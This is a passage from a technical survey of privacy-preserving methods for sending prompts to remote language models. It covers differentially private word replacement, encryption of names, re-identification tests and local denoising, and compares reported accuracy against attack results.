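Cape keeps the whole vocabulary as the list but changes both the scores and how the device uses them to draw a replacement. Wu and colleagues presented it at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning. They point out that "enjoyable" and "unenjoyable" have similar embeddings despite their opposite meanings, so embedding distance alone is a poor way to choose a replacement.

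The device leaves 179 stop words and 32 punctuation marks unchanged. For every other token, a small local model, either BERT or GPT-2, first calculates how well each token in the vocabulary would fit in that position. The device limits this context score, L, to a fixed maximum. It also measures each candidate's distance from the original and scales it to a number d between 0 and 1. The combined score is

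√L · e^(−d)

The candidate must therefore suit the sentence and resemble the original. But context can't reliably separate opposites, since "good" and "bad" fit most of the same sentences. In a sample at ε = 14, "often affecting journey" became "highly painful journey".

The device then divides the range between the lowest and highest scores into 50 intervals of equal width, called buckets. It uses the exponential mechanism to choose a bucket by its average score, then picks a token from that bucket uniformly at random.

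In the earlier example, the 10,000 unrelated words would all fall into one bucket, while the original and the near-synonym would each have their own. With ε still set to 2, the device would again keep the original 46% of the time, and the 17% chance of drawing an unrelated word would be split among all 10,000.

The improvement weakens privacy. Suppose that each word in this vocabulary has a score of 1 for itself, 0.8 for one near-synonym and 0 for everything else. A user who writes "asthma" sends "asthma" 46% of the time, while a user who writes an unrelated word sends "asthma" only 0.0017% of the time. The ratio is about 27,000, which corresponds to an ε of 10.2 instead of 2. At the same ε of 10.2, Warner's randomized response would keep the original word 73% of the time, although it would not favour the near-synonym.

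Wu and colleagues include this extra privacy loss in their theorem, which guarantees ε plus the logarithm of the ratio between the largest and smallest bucket sizes. They put that logarithm at about 8, so the budgets from 1 to 20 in their experiments correspond to about 9 to 28 in ordinary local DP.

They tested Cape mainly with Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, without training it on perturbed text. The model classified movie reviews as positive or negative and judged whether a passage answered a question (the QNLI task). To measure privacy, they ran the same ten-nearest-tokens attack on the words that Cape may change. The table shows results for the BERT version.

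| Stated ε | ε including the bucket cost | Movie review accuracy | QNLI accuracy | Movie review tokens whose original is among the attacker's ten guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 9 | 58% | 52% | 6% |
| 6 | about 14 | 65% | 54% | 19% |
| 10 | about 18 | 77% | 60% | 32% |
| 14 | about 22 | 83% | 68% | 59% |
| 20 | about 28 | 91% | 76% | 91% |
| No perturbation | none | 93% | 77% | 100% |

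On QNLI, where guessing gives about 51% accuracy, accuracy barely improved until the privacy budget was large enough for the attack to find a third of the originals in the movie reviews. Recovering nearly all the lost accuracy on either task required a budget at which the attack found nine in ten.

For text generation, a server continued perturbed passages from Wikipedia, and a local copy of the Qwen model revised the continuation using the original passage. On a 100-point scale, the similarity between the revised text and the answer to an unperturbed prompt rose from 48 at ε = 1 to 62 at ε = 20, compared with 65 without perturbation. CusText scored 58 at ε = 1. Because the local model used the original passage, these scores do not show how useful the perturbed prompt was by itself.

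The context score improved the trade-off. Wu and colleagues tried several weightings for Cape and got the worst results when they removed the score, though making it too strong also hurt performance. But the attack in this comparison ignores context, so it can't exploit a replacement fitting the sentence for the same reason the original did.

Scoring by context also weakens the privacy bound for a single word, though the bound for a whole prompt of a given length stays the same. The local model uses the original neighbouring words, so changing one word can change the scores at every other position. When each word is scored separately, the change uses only one word's privacy budget. With Cape, each of the other draws may also reveal something about the changed word.

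### DP3: one replacement per word in a conversation

All these methods draw a new replacement each time a word appears. Someone who asks five questions about asthma gives an observer at least five independent draws to compare, and the model may receive five different illnesses. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (*DP3*, 2026) tried to solve both problems by drawing only once. When a token first appears in a conversation, the device draws a replacement and records it in a mapping table. Every later occurrence gets the same replacement, so repeating the question gives the observer no new sample.

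New tokens go through a procedure similar to Cape's. A local BERT model reads the conversation so far and calculates attention weights, which determine how much each token's representation draws on the others. The device uses these weights to build a representation of each token in context. The score is

0.7 · 1/(1 + distance) + 0.3 · contextual similarity

The device sorts the candidates into buckets and applies the exponential mechanism twice, first to choose a bucket and then to choose a token within it. Each draw uses half of the privacy budget. Choosing by score within the bucket, instead of uniformly at random, makes higher-scoring candidates more likely to be chosen.

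Zheng and colleagues sent the perturbed questions to Qwen3-Max, a large commercial model from Alibaba, and used the same model to check whether each answer matched the reference answer. The questions came from MT-Bench-101, which contains multi-turn mathematical and general reasoning problems, and from hCHARP, whose questions depend on earlier parts of the conversation. They tested budgets from 1 to 20 and averaged the results over ten runs.

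DP3 gave the best trade-off between accuracy and protection against the ten-nearest-tokens attack, and it did well in most tests against a BERT model that guessed the original words. In the first turn of a conversation, it was sometimes slightly worse than the older methods, but its advantage grew in later turns. On hCHARP at ε = 10, its Rouge-L score was 82, compared with 77 for Cape, 74 for SanText and 20 for RANTEXT.

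To separate the effect of the mapping table from the rest of the design, Zheng and colleagues added the table to each older method and measured accuracy on MT-Bench-101 at a stated ε of 1.

| Method | Accuracy without the mapping table | Accuracy with the mapping table |
|---|---|---|
| SanText | 15.8% | 18.1% |
| CusText | 3.6% | 4.1% |
| RANTEXT | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Cape | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| DP3 | 2.0% | 18.3% |

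Without the table, DP3's context scores and two-stage buckets did worse than Cape's. With it, DP3 was only slightly ahead of SanText, a method from five years earlier, and both were wrong more than 80% of the time. However, the stated budgets differ greatly, since SanText's ε of 1 corresponds to an ordinary budget of about 15 for the most distant words.

Zheng and colleagues claim that DP3's total budget per token is the sum of the two halves, with nothing added for the buckets. The proof overlooks that a different original word would produce different buckets. At ε = 0, a differentially private method must ignore its input completely. DP3 would choose a bucket and then a word within it, each with equal probability. The original word always has the highest possible score, so it probably shares the top bucket with few other words. If it is alone there and there are five buckets, the device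 returns it 20% of the time, whichever word it is. The output still depends heavily on the input, so DP3 needs an extra term for bucket size, as Cape does.

The mapping table leaves a separate gap in the privacy guarantee, because the device has to look at the original text to know where to paste each stored replacement. Zheng and colleagues argue that this copying is post-processing and uses no privacy budget. But if the user writes "who" twice, the outputs always match, while "who" followed by "what" usually gives two different outputs. An observer who sees different outputs can therefore be certain that the original words were different. The guarantee holds only between conversations with the same pattern of repeated words.

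In one example at ε = 1, "Who is the tallest currently?" became "ankle is the tallest ankle ?", and a later "who" became "ankle" again. This consistency can help a model follow a conversation, but a bad first replacement stays for the rest of it. A fixed mapping is also a substitution cipher, so the replacements for common words are also common. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge both problems and note that the table loses its advantage when users rephrase, because new words need new draws.

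### What a better list costs

Whether a shorter or better-scored list improves both privacy and usefulness depends on how privacy is measured. The stated ε values can't be compared directly, because ε means something different for each list. The next table shows Wu and colleagues' movie review results at the lowest budget they tested where each method reached at least 75% accuracy, with the budget converted to ordinary local DP.

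| Method | Stated ε | Accuracy | Approximate budget in ordinary local DP |
|---|---|---|---|
| SanText | 3 | 76% | 45 |
| CusText | 10 | 82% | None that covers words in different groups |
| RANTEXT | 20 | 80% | 29, if the sum of its two budgets were valid |
| Cape | 10 | 77% | 18 |

Cape improves on SanText by this measure. But at a budget of 18, randomized response on Cape's 30,522-token vocabulary could send 99.95% of tokens unchanged and still meet the guarantee. Cape did much better, since an attacker with ten guesses per token missed the original for two-thirds of the tokens Cape may change. Its protection at this budget therefore comes from how it happens to spread its replacements, which only attacks can measure.

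Ablation tests, which change one part of a method at a time, show the same trade-off between privacy and accuracy within each method. With 200 buckets instead of 50, Cape's privacy score at ε = 1 rose by about 10 points, but its accuracy dropped quickly. When Zheng and colleagues gave embedding distance a weight above 0.7 in DP3, accuracy improved only slightly, while the attack success rate rose quickly.

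An attacker who knows the lists and scoring formulas can also calculate how likely each possible original was to produce the observed word, and researchers have used Bayes' rule to attack SanText and CusText this way. For CusText, that calculation starts with only 20 possibilities, and they are all good guesses at the original word because the list contains only good replacements for it.

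## Perturbing only the sensitive parts

Most words in a prompt are harmless. Suppose a financial adviser sends this request:

"Anna Keller is 46 and holds account 55301872. Draft a letter asking her bank about pension plans for someone of her age."

Only four of the 22 words are private: the two parts of the name, the age and the account number. A method that leaves each word unchanged 90% of the time would still alter at least one of the other 18 in 85% of attempts. Randomizing every word also divides the privacy budget, so with a total of ε = 2, each word gets about 0.09. A device that randomizes only the age can use the whole budget on it.

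Noise can also change the wrong words. *Risk-Aware Privacy Preservation for LLM Inference* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a diabetic patient who gets a stomach ache after starting the drug metformin. At ε = 8, a method that treated all tokens alike kept "diabetes" and "metformin" but changed "stomachache" to "nauseaache", although the user needed help with the symptom and had more reason to hide the diagnosis. In the paper's experiments, such methods leaked up to 72% of the sensitive information even at ε = 0.1.

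### Prϵϵmpt: encrypting names and adding noise to numbers

Roy Chowdhury, Glukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Prϵϵmpt*, treat sensitive values differently depending on whether the model needs to reason about them. Their program, Prϵϵmpt, runs on the user's device or on an employer's computers:

1. It creates a secret key for the user, who also chooses a privacy budget.
2. A named-entity recognizer, a model that finds and labels items such as names and dates, marks each sensitive value with its type. The type depends on the sentence, since 53 can be an age or a house number.
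3. The program encrypts values that matter only for their form, such as names and account numbers. It uses format-preserving encryption, which turns a value into another valid value of the same form, so an eight-digit number becomes a different eight-digit number.
4. It adds metric DP noise to values that the model may need to calculate with, such as ages and salaries.
5. When the reply arrives, the recognizer marks it too, and the program decrypts the names and account numbers with the key.

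For the pension request, the result might look like this:

| Original | Treatment | What the server receives | What the user reads in the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna Keller | Encryption | Julia Brandt | Anna Keller |
| 55301872 | Encryption | 82046619 | 55301872 |
| 46 | Metric DP noise | 44 | 44 |

The age stays wrong because the program keeps no record of the noise. The program chooses which age to send using the same weights as SanText, with the difference in years as the distance. At ε = 1, the age is unchanged 24% of the time and within five years of the true age 94% of the time. That hides whether Keller is 45 or 46, but not whether she is 46 or 66. To protect ages up to ten years apart as strongly as ordinary differential privacy does at ε = 1, the user must lower ε to 0.1. The age is then wrong by about 15 years on average, so the letter might be written for someone much younger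 or older than Keller.

If a prompt contains several such numbers, the program divides the budget equally among them. The user can also supply rules that link them. For example, if a rule links a monthly salary to an annual one, the program adds noise only to the monthly figure and multiplies the result by 12, which uses no extra budget.

The program stores only the key, not a table of replacements like DP3's, so it can restore replies in any order. But the encryption is deterministic, so under the published algorithm Anna Keller becomes Julia Brandt in every prompt, and the provider can link all the requests about her. The program may also "decrypt" a name that the model introduced, unless the user supplies the original prompt for comparison.

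The formal analysis imagines an attacker who picks two prompts that differ only in their marked values, receives the altered version of one, and guesses which it was. The attacker's advantage is 0 for pure guessing and 1 for always being right. The published theorem limits this advantage to e^(l·ε) plus a negligible amount, where l is the largest difference between the paired numbers. That limit is never below 1, so it rules out nothing. Metric DP does give a usable limit:

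(e^(l·ε) − 1) / (e^(l·ε) + 1)

At ε = 1, this is 0.46 for ages one year apart and more than 0.999 for ages ten years apart.

The experiments mainly measured usefulness, which encryption reduced only slightly. GPT-4o's German translations of sentences with encrypted names scored 0.278 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, compared with 0.287 for the originals. GPT-4 answered every question about invented customer orders correctly when the encryption preserved the format of the values, but only 71% when random bytes replaced them. On questions about stories, the answers had a similarity of 0.93 to those for the unaltered text.

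Adding noise to numbers reduced usefulness more. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues perturbed every figure except the years in company financial reports and asked GPT-4o to calculate with them. The median error in its answers was 40% at ε = 0.1, 8% at ε = 0.5 and 2% at ε = 2, compared with zero on the original reports.

None of these tests measured whether an attacker could work out the hidden values from the rest of the text. In the story test, the program replaced the characters' names but left the plot, which may be enough to recognize a well-known book.

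### DP-Fusion: limiting what the output reveals

Prϵϵmpt hides values from the company that runs the model, while *DP-Fusion* (Thareja, Nakov and colleagues, 2026) hides them from people who read the model's output. Suppose Keller's bank wants to give a contractor a paraphrase of its notes about her. The bank marks the sensitive spans and sorts them into groups, such as names and dates. It then runs its own language model on a version of the notes with every marked span removed, and on other versions that each restore one group.

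For each next word, the language model computes a probability distribution from every version of the text. DP-Fusion blends each group's distribution with the one from the fully redacted text, using as much of the group's distribution as a fixed limit on the Rényi divergence allows. Rényi divergence measures how far apart two distributions are. DP-Fusion then averages the blends, draws a word from the result and repeats the process.

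Suppose the age is the only marked group and the next word will be "forties" or "fifties". Without the age, the model assigns each word a 50% probability. With it, "forties" gets 98%. DP-Fusion would give "forties" about 65% at the loosest limit in the experiments and about 55% at the strictest. A stricter limit therefore gives the contractor a weaker hint about the age.

These hints add up over a document. For paraphrases of up to 900 tokens, the average total ε ranged from 16 to 66, and even at 16 the formal bound allows probabilities to differ by a factor of almost nine million. Attacks are therefore a better guide to the protection. Thareja and colleagues paraphrased European Court of Human Rights cases and had an attacker choose the true value from five candidates, so random guessing would succeed 20% of the time. They measured usefulness by perplexity, which is lower when the method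 predicts the original text better and is 1 at best.

| Method | Perplexity | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase of the original | 1.03 | 63% |
| Paraphrase after redaction | 1.46 | 28% |
| DP-Fusion, strictest limit | 1.46 | 26% |
| DP-Fusion, loosest limit | 1.43 | 29% |

DP-Fusion did far better than earlier differentially private ways of generating text, but it barely improved on deleting the marked spans. Thareja and colleagues attribute this to the small number of sensitive words in these documents, and saw a larger gap on medical text. Their proof assumes that one group of sensitive words reveals nothing about another, which fails if a document contains both a birth date and an age.

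DP-Fusion doesn't protect Keller from whoever runs it, because they must have the full notes. A user could run it on their own computer and send the paraphrase to a remote model, but the experiments used a model with seven billion parameters, which must run once on the redacted text and once for every group to generate each word.

### Letting the user decide what is sensitive

Rap-LI, Liu and colleagues' system, runs on the user's side and works with commercial chatbots. It gives every token a risk label and shows the labels to the user, who can change them. Riskier tokens get smaller privacy budgets. The exponential mechanism draws each replacement from a list of similar tokens, and the length of the list also depends on the risk. Rap-LI improved protection against leaks by 52% on average compared with methods of similar usefulness.

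In the diabetes example, the user chose to keep "stomachache", and Rap-LI replaced "metformin" with "phenformin". Phenformin is a closely related drug, but most countries withdrew it decades ago because of a dangerous side effect, so a model could easily give advice about the wrong problem.

*Profile-DP* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to assistants that store facts about their users and add them to each request. The user marks each fact as shared or withheld. The guarantee covers any two profiles that agree on every shared fact, however their withheld facts differ. The device sends shared facts unchanged and replaces each withheld fact with a broad category, such as an occupational group, which the exponential mechanism draws from a public list. Every user has the same list, so the proof avoids the problem that CusText had with words in different groups.

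A shared fact can reveal a withheld one. In one example, the user shares the job title "cultural project manager" and withholds a work history of internships in cultural projects. A step called policy closure finds such links using only the field types and the sharing choices, then replaces the job title with "Managers". The formal guarantee does not cover this protection, but removing it consistently increased leaks in tests of one variant.

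The full method kept 89% of the shared facts, while methods that rewrote the whole profile kept at most 18% when they leaked as little. The full method's measured disclosure of withheld facts never exceeded 35%, even at a privacy budget of 8,192, probably because a broad category reveals little at any ε. On profiles written as ordinary prose, DP-Fusion gave more useful answers and was the better choice up to a budget of 256, but its disclosure rose to 73% at larger budgets.

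### When the detector misses something

An earlier version of *Prϵϵmpt* (2025) reports that the program found 96% of the sensitive values in the translation test and 92% of the characters' names in the stories. Each story had about eight names, so if the misses were independent, about half of the stories would have reached the server with at least one real name.

Accuracy also depends heavily on the recognizer. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues trained theirs on ten kinds of sensitive data. On English passwords, it scored 0.98 out of 1 on a measure that counts both misses and false alarms, while Llama-3.1 8B, a general-purpose open model of similar size, scored 0.24.

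The Prϵϵmpt paper argues that detection is a separate problem from protection, and that the system will improve as recognizers do. It also includes a theorem that covers detector errors by assuming the attacker has the missed values and bounding what the attacker can learn about the rest. This is a sound way to analyse the encryption, but it doesn't protect a password that the recognizer missed. The earlier version of the paper warns that ignoring such limits could give users a false sense of safety.

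Another way to avoid missing sensitive spans is to mark too much. Thareja and colleagues assume that annotators catch every sensitive span, even if they also mark harmless ones. An off-the-shelf tagger missed 3.9% of the spans in their court cases, and they suggest tuning it to miss fewer. But each extra marked span makes the prompt somewhat less useful, and a tagger tuned to miss nothing would mark much of the prompt.

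*Protecting User Prompts Via Character-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) uses no detector. The device randomly changes individual letters throughout the prompt, and the remote model guesses the original words before it answers. It can easily guess common words but not rare ones. In the tests, the model recovered ordinary words much more often than tagged personal details, which it recovered about as rarely as random strings. The method works well for an account number, but the model could probably restore sensitive words that are common, such as "depression" and "divorce".

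### Unmarked words can identify a person

Even if a system detected every name and number, the rest of the text could still identify someone. Several researchers have tested this risk using a set of 1,250 interviews about AI use at work that Anthropic published after removing names. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Tianshi Li (2026) linked 6 of 24 interviews with scientists to specific published works, using ordinary AI tools with web search and a few plain instructions. According to *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026), the clues include research methods, equipment and a person's role in a project.

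Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-identification*, compared defences on 53 interviews whose speakers an AI agent had already identified. The defences included Presidio, Microsoft's tool for removing names and similar details, and DP-MLM, which perturbs the whole text by drawing each word from a language model's predictions. Their own system, AURA, looks for details that might identify the speaker and rewrites only those. Three AI models with web search tried to identify the speakers from each version, and another model checked how much information about the speakers and their views remained.

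| Defence | Speakers identified, out of 53 | Information kept |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 26 to 40 | 96% |
| AURA, with details chosen for each speaker | 0 to 7 | 72% to 76% |
| DP-MLM, ε = 10 per word | 0 | 0% |
| DP-MLM, ε = 140 per word | 4 to 10 | 59% |

Removing the usual categories of personal detail failed to protect at least half of the speakers from two of the attackers and nearly half from the third. Perturbing the whole text did no better than AURA at any setting that kept the text useful. But AURA offers no formal guarantee, and it starts by giving the original interview to a model with web search. An organization preparing interviews for publication may accept that, but someone protecting a private prompt would disclose its details through the searches.

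Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, confirmed the result on artificial interviews based on real people, so they could check every identification. After Presidio masked the names, at least one attacker still identified 85% of the 143 people. Presidio changed only 0.42% of the characters, leaving identifying clues in ordinary phrases, such as a job description next to a project and a period of time. Replacing personal details with plausible false ones cut the attackers' average success rate from 75% to 34%, but several models treated the contradictions as transcription errors and still gave the right name.

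These rates overstate the danger for a typical prompt. Wen and Li chose people who had described themselves publicly on Reddit, and each interview contains about 800 words of the speaker's own answers. When they attacked all 1,250 real interviews, they could verify only 43 matches, or 3.4%. The pension request contains far fewer clues than an interview. But a long medical history or a complaint against an employer may contain as many, and a recognizer would leave most of them in place.

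### Secrets without a sensitive word

The earlier version of *Prϵϵmpt* gives the example "My neighbor is in an abusive marriage." The sentence as a whole is private, but no single word in it is sensitive, so a recognizer has nothing to mark. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues exclude such cases from Prϵϵmpt's scope. They argue that isolated values such as card numbers are the most immediate risk, and that sensitive data often comes in tables, where a program can find it reliably.

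Ganesh and colleagues argue that the deeper problem is that language has no universal unit of sensitive information. Differential privacy hides only the differences between neighbouring inputs, and when a method perturbs only the words marked as sensitive, all neighbouring inputs share the unmarked words. The guarantee for the pension request therefore does not protect the fact that a client wants a pension plan.

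Asking the user what is sensitive, as Rap-LI and Profile-DP do, avoids the need for a universal rule. It works best with a fixed list of fields that the user can review once. With free text, the user would have to review every new prompt and work out what the remaining words reveal together. The user may also need to exempt some values from protection when the answer depends on them. For example, if someone asks about a fault in a particular product, encrypting the product code makes the model answer about a different product.

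## Denoising the result so that the answer is useful again

A device that adds noise to a prompt has access to the original text and the exact noise, which the server does not. Denoising aims to use this information to repair the server's answer. The device can then add more noise than a remote model could normally handle, because the answer only has to be good enough to repair.

In *Split-and-Denoise*, Mai, Yan and colleagues (2024) argue that the user's device should do the denoising. They reason that a server able to remove the noise from its own output could probably reconstruct the input too, and derive a lower limit on the error of server-side denoising. Denoising on the device uses the original text, so the post-processing rule doesn't cover the result. The result doesn't need that protection while it stays on the device, but if the user pastes part of it into the next prompt, that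 is a new release and needs its own noise.

Other designs denoise the result on the server, mainly for users whose devices can't run a model. The server never sees the original text, so the post-processing rule does apply.

### Split-and-Denoise: a small model offsets the noise

Split-and-Denoise is for people who use a remote model to turn text into text embeddings. A company might want these in order to sort customers' letters by topic with a small classifier of its own. The method has five steps:

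1. The device looks up each token's embedding in a copy of the model's embedding table. This is the only part of the remote model that it runs.
2. It adds the same noise as the noise-and-search method, which gives metric DP.
3. It clips the result, meaning that it shrinks any noisy vector that is longer than the longest embedding to that length. It then records the exact difference between each clipped vector and the original.
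4. It sends the clipped vectors. The server runs the rest of the model on them and returns one noisy text embedding.
5. A small neural network on the device, the denoiser, reads the noisy text embedding, the clipped vectors and the recorded differences. It outputs a cleaner text embedding.

Clipping matters because the noise can be very large. BERT Base has 768 numbers per token, so the noise has an average length of about 7.7 at ε = 100 and about 77,000 at ε = 0.01. Clipping uses only the noisy vector and a public limit, so it does not weaken the privacy guarantee. On T5 Large, a Google model with 770 million parameters, clipping raised scores by an average of 7.5% to 15.5%, depending on the task.

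The provider trains the denoiser, since only the provider has the whole model. It takes public text, adds random noise, and runs the model on both the clean and the noisy versions. It then adjusts the denoiser D to minimize

E[ ‖D(eₙ, X̃, Z) − e_c‖² ]

where eₙ is the noisy text embedding, X̃ the clipped vectors, Z the recorded differences and e_c the text embedding of the clean version. Mai and colleagues used nearly 100,000 passages from 20 public datasets, and training took between 3 and 30 hours on one graphics card. Users download the finished denoiser, so the provider needs none of their text to train it.

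Mai and colleagues tested the method by training a small classifier on the repaired embeddings for each of four tasks. Accuracy was 4% to 5% lower on average than with clean embeddings, but this small drop makes the method look better than it is. On CoLA, which tests whether a model can tell if a sentence is grammatical, BERT Base reached 69% at ε = 100 and 75% without noise. About 70% of the sentences in CoLA are grammatical, so a classifier that labeled every sentence grammatical would do as well as BERT Base did at ε = 100.

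AUC is a better measure for such lopsided tasks. It is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The table compares Split-and-Denoise with three methods that don't repair the output. Qu and colleagues tested two of them, which send either noisy token embeddings or the words nearest to them. The third, RAPT, perturbs the text and trains a short prefix that helps the model process the perturbed text.

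| Remote model and task | ε | Noisy embeddings | Nearest words | RAPT | Split-and-Denoise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base, duplicate questions (QQP) | 100 | 0.535 | 0.513 | 0.528 | 0.675 |
| GPT-2 Medium, paraphrases in news (MRPC) | 100 | 0.530 | 0.498 | 0.539 | 0.573 |
| T5 Base, whether one sentence implies another (RTE) | 0.1 | 0.537 | 0.537 | 0.533 | 0.611 |

The privacy budgets differ because T5's token embeddings lie much further apart, so T5 needs a smaller ε for similar protection. Split-and-Denoise did best in every comparison, but the methods it was compared with were barely better than guessing.

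Mai and colleagues also moved the denoiser to the server, where it had only the noisy vectors and not the user's extra knowledge. Scores fell by more than 10% in almost all cases, and most were below 0.55.

The denoiser may help too much, because it in effect has access to the clean text. Subtracting the recorded differences from the clipped vectors gives the original token embeddings. At ε = 0.01, the clipped vectors are almost pure noise, and Mai and colleagues measured a correlation below 0.005 with the originals. The server's output can then contain very little information about the text. Yet BERT Base scored 0.650 on QQP, compared with 0.675 at ε = 100. Much of that score most likely comes from the denoiser processing the clean text on the device.

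A later test also suggests that the remote model contributes little. Gu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private and Communication Efficient Large Language Model Split Inference*, reran the method on QQP at three noise levels. AUC was 0.673 when a simple attack could recover 2% of the tokens, and 0.646 with less noise, when the attack could recover 40%. If the remote model were contributing much, less noise should have raised the score. Running the denoiser without the server's embedding would settle the question, but the original paper's ablation tests don't include that.

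The denoiser also needs more training when the language model changes. When Mai and colleagues trained BERT Base further on 60,000 new examples, the old denoiser's AUC on MRPC dropped to 0.575. Training the denoiser on another 1,000 examples brought the AUC back to 0.631.

They acknowledge three limits. On larger models, such as the 6.7-billion-parameter OPT, the repaired embeddings were closer to the clean ones but still not good enough for the tasks. They suspect that larger models transform the text in more complicated ways, which makes the noise harder to undo. The denoiser also has to grow with the remote model. Finally, the method returns a text embedding, so it can't write an answer. A model generates text one token at a time and feeds each token back in, so an early error would distort everything after it.

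### HiddenEcho: repairing the noise layer by layer

In *HiddenEcho*, Li, Li and Yang (2026) kept 27 layers of Qwen2-1.5B on the server and compared the hidden states for clean and noisy inputs after each layer. The gap widened from layer to layer, and at ε = 100 the mean squared error was 14.69 by the last layer.

They explain that each layer can multiply the noise it receives. If every layer increased it by 10%, 27 layers would make it 13 times larger. A denoiser that sees only the final output has to remove all the accumulated noise at once, so HiddenEcho corrects it in stages. The server sends back compressed hidden states from several layers, and a narrow network on the device starts from the clean token embeddings and processes these states in order. At each stage, a learned gate decides how much to take from the server's hidden state and how much from the device's previous result. This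 reduced the error at the last layer to 8.31.

The accompanying proof assumes that each layer amplifies the noise and that each correction shrinks it, so the evidence for both claims comes from the measurements.

Sending every layer's hidden state takes a lot of bandwidth, so before training, the server estimates how strongly each layer affects the final output. It then sends only the hidden states of the most influential layers. It also learns to compress these states while keeping the information relevant to the task.

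HiddenEcho trains its local denoising network while the user adapts the remote model to a task, so there is no ready-made denoiser to download and the user needs labelled examples. The table shows AUC for Qwen2-1.5B at ε = 100, with the score for ordinary training on clean text in the last column.

| Task | Noise without repair | Split-and-Denoise | HiddenEcho, all layers | HiddenEcho, selected layers | No noise |
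|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases in news (MRPC) | 0.551 | 0.513 | 0.646 | 0.660 | 0.920 |
| Sentiment of financial news | 0.596 | 0.558 | 0.875 | 0.857 | 0.976 |
| Topics of BBC News articles | 0.648 | 0.627 | 0.685 | 0.732 | 0.998 |

HiddenEcho scores much higher than the other methods, but on two of the three tasks it remains far below the clean score. Sending fewer layers sometimes helped, apparently because the full version overfitted to small training sets. Split-and-Denoise did worse than no repair, which Li and colleagues attribute to its fixed denoiser, since it couldn't adapt as training changed the remote model.

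It is again unclear how much the remote model contributes. On financial sentiment, AUC rose only from 0.857 to 0.866 between ε = 100 and ε = 6,000, even though the noise became 60 times smaller. Two ablation tests suggest that the server's hidden states matter. When the local network received the clean embeddings and only the last layer's state, AUC at ε = 100 fell to 0.573. When it received the intermediate states but noisy embeddings, AUC fell to 0.567. Neither test trained the local network on the clean text alone, which would help a user decide whether to send anything to the server.

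HiddenEcho can also generate text. The next table gives BLEU scores for T5 Large, on a scale of 100.

| Task | ε | Noise without repair | HiddenEcho, all layers | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to French translation | 20 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 34.0 |
| English to French translation | 30 | 15.6 | 20.1 | 34.0 |
| English to French translation | 40 | 24.6 | 26.4 | 34.0 |
| Summaries of chats | 20 | 2.4 | 4.6 | 24.4 |
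| Summaries of chats | 30 | 14.6 | 20.6 | 24.4 |
| Summaries of chats | 40 | 20.2 | 21.9 | 24.4 |

Denoising helped most at ε = 30. At ε = 20 the translations were useless with or without it, so heavy noise still ruins generated text even when the device knows exactly what noise was added. At ε = 40, a competing method that trains a network to produce the noise scored 29.8 on translation, higher than HiddenEcho, but it let an attacker recover about twice as many tokens.

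Li and colleagues concede that the formal guarantee covers only the noisy embeddings. During training, the device also sends gradients to the server. These are the correction signals a network learns from, and they have no differential privacy guarantee.

### InferDPT: a local model rewrites the answer

Split-and-Denoise and HiddenEcho need a provider that accepts vectors and shares its embedding table, while InferDPT works with any chatbot. The device perturbs the document word by word, for instance with RANTEXT, and sends it with an ordinary instruction such as "extend this text". The chatbot continues the perturbed document, so its reply is garbled too. A small language model on the device then uses the original document and the reply to write the final answer. Tong and colleagues call this step the extraction module.

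The idea came from an observation about GPT-4. Tong and colleagues had it continue the same news text 100 times and collected all the words it used. When it continued perturbed versions of the text, many of these words turned up again, and the number grew as ε rose. In their example, the original text is about a man who has waited 19 years for a visa. The perturbed text is about a woman "staying 28 day" and makes little sense. GPT-4 still continued it with a woman's hopes for a new life in the United States. The local model kept GPT-4's phrases but restored the facts from the original, so the continuation became about the man's dreams of a new life there.

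The local model needs no special training. It is prompted to continue the original text, using the garbled reply as its main writing material and making the result fit the original.

In the main tests, GPT-4 was the remote model and Vicuna, a 2023 open model with seven billion parameters, ran locally. Each system was given the first 50 tokens of an article and wrote the next 100. The clearest gain was on MAUVE, which scores from 0 to 1 how closely a collection of machine-written texts resembles human-written ones.

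| Source of the articles | GPT-4 on the original | Vicuna alone | InferDPT with RANTEXT, ε = 1 | InferDPT with RANTEXT, ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail news | 0.671 | 0.197 | 0.542 | 0.587 |
| Wikipedia | 0.453 | 0.158 | 0.245 | 0.274 |
| Scientific papers | 0.736 | 0.366 | 0.359 | 0.395 |

On news, the garbled reply closed most of the gap between Vicuna and GPT-4. It barely helped on scientific papers, perhaps partly because RANTEXT deletes their many unusual terms.

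They also measured coherence, the similarity in meaning between the original text and its continuation. On news at ε = 3, InferDPT scored 0.736, Vicuna alone 0.627 and GPT-4 0.632. InferDPT probably scored higher than GPT-4 because this measure depends more on staying close to the given text than on writing well.

Gu and colleagues repeated the coherence test with other models and found no benefit from the remote reply. They used Llama3-8B as the remote model, Wikipedia text, and three different local models. At four noise levels, with attackers recovering between 2% and 20% of the tokens, the scores hardly moved:

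| Local model | Local model alone | InferDPT with this local model |
|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT | 0.520 | 0.515 to 0.519 |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.695 | 0.639 to 0.665 |
| Llama2-7B | 0.772 | 0.735 to 0.748 |

They explain that the local model has the original text in its instruction, so it can ignore the garbled reply and write the continuation itself.

The two papers' results may differ partly because their tests did. Gu and colleagues reported only coherence for this comparison, while the gain from GPT-4 was largest on MAUVE. Their remote model was also about the same size as the largest local one, so it had little to add. But size can't fully explain the difference. With the much larger Qwen2.5-72B as the remote model and OPT-1.3B on the device, InferDPT scored about 0.65, still below OPT-1.3B alone, while the remote model scored 0.803 on clean text. On current evidence, the extraction step makes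 a weak local model's text read more like human writing when the remote model is much stronger. Nobody has shown that it passes on the remote model's knowledge or reasoning, which are the usual reasons for paying for one.

### PRISM: the cloud drafts an outline

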